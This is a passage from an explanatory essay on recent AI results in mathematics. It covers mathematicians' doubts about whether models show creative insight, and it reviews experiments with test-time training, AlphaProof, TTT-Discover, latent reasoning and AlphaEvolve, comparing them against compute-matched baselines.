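In all of these results, models solved problems that people had already stated. The evidence that they can do this is now very strong, because programs have checked the proofs and people had tried and failed to find them. Many mathematicians accept this evidence but say that something else is missing.

Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford told the news agency AFP, in the Straits Times article, that models still don't make the "leaps of creativity" that create new mathematics. He added that the companies may make this their next target. His point is that the best mathematicians do something models have not done, so he could accept the objection that few human papers create new mathematics either.

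The solutions alone don't settle this. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often rearrange existing techniques, and that experts need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist who sits on OpenAI's mathematics advisory panel, told Hindustan Times that a problem's importance depends on the new avenues it opens and what its proof reveals about other problems. By that test, a theory's worth can be judged only after other people have used it. The results from September and October are too recent for that, so the lack of evidence for new theories is so far only weak evidence that there are none.

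James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that people had found it very hard to extract any understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. It is 166 pages long, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. Maynard and at least 24 other Fields medallists signed an open letter in September about the conflict between the companies' goals and those of mathematics. The signatories worry that companies using open problems to test their models may close off lines of research without producing new techniques or questions.

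A badly written proof can contain a good idea, even though an insight usually makes an argument shorter and clearer, as counting colours does on the cut chessboard. Buckmaster said that the first AI-written proof Alpöge sent him was "the most horrendous" he had ever read, but the pair still thought it worth rewriting. Astra's solution to problem 1 used a sequence of matrices. When Bloom tried to understand it, he found that he could describe it more naturally in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points in space. The model solved the problem and Bloom found the better way of seeing it, which is a reason to treat these as separate achievements.

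Choosing a question is a third skill. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their test doesn't measure it. They quote Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results used to prove a larger one) than to prove them. Litt's remark suggests that the skills overlap, because a model that writes a 166-page proof has to decide which intermediate results to aim for. Models can therefore choose small questions when they need the answers to solve a larger one.

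There is much less evidence that models can choose the larger questions. Mathew suggested the Jacobian question, the Clay Institute had set the Navier–Stokes problem, and Erdős or people he admired had asked everything in Bloom's test. The October release may be an exception. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of its questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspected the model had posed them, rather than anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, the release contains the first large collection of questions from a model, but OpenAI would have to say where each question came from before mathematicians could judge whether the model's were worth asking. OpenAI's advisory panel has recommended that AI companies publish how they select problems, along with Lean proofs.

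## Experiments that add the supposed missing ingredient

People who think models lack an ingredient of insight have named several candidates, and researchers have built working versions of most of them. If an ingredient is missing, adding it should help more than using the same amount of computation for ordinary reasoning. The amounts have to match because nearly every addition makes a model do more computation, which usually helps by itself.

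### Training on the puzzle's own examples

The candidate that Educating Silicon favoured was learning during use. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, tried it on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. For each puzzle, their method works as follows:

1. A program makes practice problems from the puzzle's own examples. It hides the output of one example, asks for it, and leaves the other examples as clues. It also flips, rotates and recolours the grids.
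2. The model trains on these practice problems, which changes only a small set of added numbers called an adapter.
3. The adapted model answers several flipped and rotated versions of the real question. The program undoes the flips and takes a vote.
4. The program discards the adapter and starts afresh on the next puzzle.

A puzzle with four examples gives four practice problems, each holding out one example. The three remaining examples can appear in six orders, which brings the total to 24 problems, and the eight ways of turning or flipping a square grid bring it to 192. Akyürek and colleagues used at most 250 practice problems per puzzle.

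A model with 8 billion weights, already trained on artificial puzzles of the same type, improved from 18.3% to 47.1% on the 400 public test puzzles. Some of that gain came from the vote. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, a 2025 paper on a similar ARC system, reports that on ARC's private puzzles, voting raised the score 2.6-fold and training on each puzzle raised it about threefold again.

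People also supplied part of what the model learned. In tests with a smaller model, Akyürek and colleagues found that leaving out the flips, rotations and recolouring cut the number of solved puzzles by 55%. The person who programmed these changes already knew that an ARC rule usually still holds when the puzzle is rotated.

The models produced the output grid directly, with no chain of thought, so the experiment didn't compare the method with ordinary reasoning using the same amount of compute. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) predicted that test-time training would become the main way for language models to handle tasks unlike their training data, but reasoning models soon overtook it on ARC. Akyürek and colleagues list a score of 82.8% for OpenAI's o3, although o3 had seen some of ARC's training puzzles.

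They also tried the method on 27 varied language tasks, where the average score rose from 50.5% to 57.8%. The method helped a lot with matching brackets and putting adjectives in the right order, but the score for working out whether a logical expression is true fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. They suggest that the training helps a model pick up a hidden pattern more than it helps with step-by-step calculation. If so, it does something that longer chains of thought might not, but they call the question open.

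### AlphaProof's practice problems

Unlike an ARC puzzle, a theorem doesn't come with examples to practise on, so AlphaProof makes its own. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes this Google DeepMind system, which writes proofs in Lean. A network with 3 billion weights suggests the next step and estimates how much of the proof remains, and a search program uses both to choose which lines of proof to follow.

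On the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates a huge number of variants, such as simpler or more general versions of the theorem. It trains on them by reinforcement learning and then returns to the original. Some variants are easy enough to prove, so they provide rewards even when the original doesn't.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) of 2024, AlphaProof solved three problems this way, taking two to three days over each. Only five human contestants solved the hardest of the three. On older IMO problems and on the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, Hubert and colleagues measured how the success rate grew with computation. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips:

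| Method | Computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search only | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row used 1,000 times as much computation as the best search, so the table can't show that learning beats searching. A rough extrapolation suggests that the two might score similarly with equal computation. Extending the search from two minutes to 12 hours, a 360-fold increase, added 10.5 percentage points on the IMO problems, or about 4.1 points for each tenfold increase. If search kept improving at that rate, 1,000 times as much would solve about 56% of the IMO problems and 53% of the Putnam problems.

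Search may well level off before then. Hubert and colleagues say that training on variants often finds proofs that more search can't reach, but the largest search in their main results took 12 TPU-hours.

The gains also differed by subject. Hubert and colleagues report that, between the second and fourth rows, success on IMO problems rose from 53.1% to 72.6% in algebra and from 61.3% to 75.7% in number theory. In combinatorics it rose from 13.5% to only 20.3%, and both of the 2024 problems that AlphaProof failed to solve were in combinatorics. The cut chessboard is also a combinatorics problem, and such problems are often hard to solve without finding a good way of looking at them. But combinatorics may just be harder to express in Lean, so these results are weak evidence about insight.

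### A comparison with the same number of attempts

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test. Its method, TTT-Discover, trains an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, on a single problem. In each of 50 rounds, the method generates 512 attempts, scores them and updates an adapter, for 25,600 attempts in all. Most attempts start from an earlier solution, usually one of the better ones. A run costs about $500.

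Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, but someone looking for a discovery needs only one excellent result. TTT-Discover therefore weights each attempt by

weight = e^(β × score) / group average of e^(β × score)

and pushes the attempt up if its weight is above 1 and down if it is below. Suppose four attempts score 0, 0, 10 and 11. Measured against the mean of 5.25, the two good attempts get similar pushes, +4.75 and +5.75. With β = 2, the new rule gives the best attempt +2.52 and the second-best −0.52. The model learns from the best attempt and treats a merely good one as a failure. (The method adjusts β as it goes, and a further penalty keeps the model from drifting too far.)

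One task was to write a fast program for a calculation used to predict protein shapes. The best human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested versions of the method with parts removed, giving each the same number of attempts.

| Weights updated | Builds on earlier solutions | Fastest program, in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5,352 |
| Yes | No | 5,274 |
| No | Yes | 2,061 |
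| Yes | Yes | 1,203 |

Training the model without letting it build on earlier solutions achieved almost nothing. Letting it build on earlier solutions with frozen weights produced most of the improvement, but only the combination beat the best human. The training objective also mattered. When the model built on earlier solutions but was trained to raise its average score, its best program took 1,986 microseconds, hardly better than with frozen weights.

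This is the best evidence that learning during use adds something that more attempts don't. The comparison doesn't use quite equal compute, because it leaves out the 50 weight updates. But the frozen version had stopped improving, so somewhat more sampling probably wouldn't have closed the gap. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions, and the table seems to report only one run of each version.

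The mathematical results are less clear-cut. In 1955 Erdős asked how to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no difference between a member of the first and a member of the second comes up too often. Splitting 1 to 4 into {1, 2} and {3, 4} gives the difference −2 twice, whereas {1, 4} and {2, 3} gives four distinct differences. For large n, the most common difference must come up at least a certain fraction of n times. Mathematicians had shown that this fraction is at most 0.380927, and an earlier AI system had lowered the bound to 0.380924. TTT-Discover lowered it to 0.380876. But 25,600 independent attempts by the same model with frozen weights reached 0.380906, so over a third of the improvement did not require learning.

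On a related problem about functions, the model changed its approach during the run without anyone steering it. It first adjusted its solution a little at a time, then turned to linear programming, a standard way of optimising under constraints, and finally kept only the constraints that were close to binding. This looks more like a person dropping a method that has stopped working, although the second step followed a published idea.

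TTT-Discover needs a score that improves gradually, which matters for a problem like the cut chessboard. A program that counted the dominoes on the board would reward a model for placing up to 30, the maximum possible, but the score would not direct it towards the colours of the squares.

### Thinking without words

At each step, a language model reduces its internal state to one token, which becomes part of its next input. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each token conveys at most 16 bits, while the internal state is a list of at least 768 numbers. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, a system that skips the token and feeds the list back in instead. The model can take several steps this way before it writes anything.

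Suppose three rules apply at some point in a logic puzzle. A model that writes a chain of thought has to pick one, follow it and come back if it fails. Hao and colleagues report that one internal state in Coconut can hold several possible next steps, so the model explores them side by side. Coconut did better than a written chain of thought on some logic tasks that need a lot of search. It also had a better balance of accuracy and efficiency, so this comparison with ordinary reasoning did take efficiency into account.

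Exploring known options in parallel is still search, however. It would help a solver choose among three rules, but not think of a fourth that the puzzle needs. CODI, a 2025 successor, is even closer to ordinary reasoning. It trains a model to give the right answer while matching the internal states of a teacher that writes out its steps. The student learns to compress written reasoning, which may use less computation but gives little reason to expect a different kind of idea.

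The models are also small. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines Coconut and CODI in GPT-2 and in models with about 1 and 4 billion weights. Success on short logic tasks at that size is weak evidence that these methods would work over a week spent on a theorem, where Educating Silicon expected small errors in the internal states to build up.

If a larger model had an insight this way, people would have trouble noticing it. People could read the decisive passages in the unit distance work because the model wrote them in words.

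### Proposing programs and keeping the best

Long search was the most ordinary candidate for the missing ingredient, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a well-developed form of it. A language model with frozen weights reads some of the best programs found so far and proposes a new one. A checker runs and scores it, and the system keeps good programs to show the model later. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems.

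They report that such a system can match or improve the best known results on long-standing problems, but they don't claim it can solve every kind of mathematical problem. It suits problems that ask for an object with good numerical properties, such as an arrangement of circles that fills as much of a square as possible. The programs can search for the object instead of describing it directly, and the system often found different search methods for the early and late stages of a problem. It was therefore improving its search methods as well as the object, although the user could suggest this approach.

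How much does the selection contribute? Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, and compared it with independent attempts by the same model. Both had 25,600 attempts:

| Problem | Better result is | Independent attempts | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's differences | lower | 0.380906 | 0.380965 |
| First problem about functions | lower | 1.51004 | 1.50719 |
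| Second problem about functions | higher | 0.9344 | 0.9449 |
| Cleaning up gene measurements | higher | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Selection did better on three of the four problems, even though OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many of its answers were cut off. On the gene measurements, it came very close to TTT-Discover's score of 0.71. On the second problem about functions, AlphaEvolve, which does not learn during use, scored 0.9610, still ahead of TTT-Discover's 0.9591. AlphaEvolve's users contributed to its results by suggesting some of the methods it tried.

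These gains favour the business-as-usual view, because the model generates ideas as before and the improvement comes from keeping the good ones and building on them.

Most proofs have no numerical score, so a search over them needs another way to evaluate them. *MaxProof*, a post from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, describes an evolutionary search over written proofs in which a trained model checks them. The company says that its M3 model passed the human gold-medal threshold on the 2025 IMO and the 2026 American olympiad. But MiniMax had also improved the underlying model, the checker and the model's ability to revise its proofs, so we can't tell from the scores how much the search added.

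### Daydreaming and lasting memory

Gwern proposed his daydreaming loop without testing it, and wrote that no system built on a language model did anything like it. TTT-Discover has a close counterpart to the loop's store of good ideas. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues let a frozen model build on its earlier programs, the running time of its fastest program fell by more than half.

The resemblance is limited because their model worked on one stated problem, while the loop draws unrelated facts at random. They also judged the programs by timing them, whereas the loop relies on a model as critic.

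A fair test of the loop would give the same model the same number of tokens in two conditions. In one, it would link random pairs of facts. In the other, it would answer a plain request for new ideas in the same fields. Experts would then rate the mixed results without knowing which condition produced each, preferably after someone had tried the ideas out. A third condition, with the pairs but without the store, would show whether ideas build on one another.

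Continual learning is less developed than the methods that train on one problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most AI systems stay the same after deployment. Research on continual learning has mostly dealt with data that change gradually, such as hourly news updates to a chatbot, and the main difficulty is learning new things without forgetting old ones. A person stuck on a problem learns instead from her own failed attempts.

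Test-time training imitates that, but a model that has adapted to one ARC puzzle carries nothing over to the next. Akyürek and colleagues tried sharing a single adapter across many tasks. It solved 24% fewer ARC puzzles than separate adapters did, perhaps because the puzzles look alike but follow conflicting rules. On the language tasks, the shared adapter did better than separate ones because practice on one kind of deduction helped with another. Whether lasting memory helps or harms may therefore depend on how much the problems have in common.

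Memory can also be kept outside the weights. A harness like the one that helped Astra in the ARC-AGI-3 games is much easier to add than continual learning.

### What the mathematical results of 2026 used

TTT-Discover produced new mathematical bounds in 2026, so learning during use has contributed something, although the improvements are in the fourth or fifth decimal place. The famous results are harder to attribute to a particular ingredient. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which used thousands of agents, is the clearest case of long search with selection, but the unit distance disproof came from an ordinary written chain of thought without search software.

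Almost all of the October results also came from single prompts, which leaves little room for an elaborate added mechanism outside the model. OpenAI has described the prompts, agents and tools used in these runs, but has not described any training on the problem itself. It has disclosed few details, so this is only weak evidence that the weights stayed frozen. Whether they stayed frozen is even less clear for the Jacobian counterexample.
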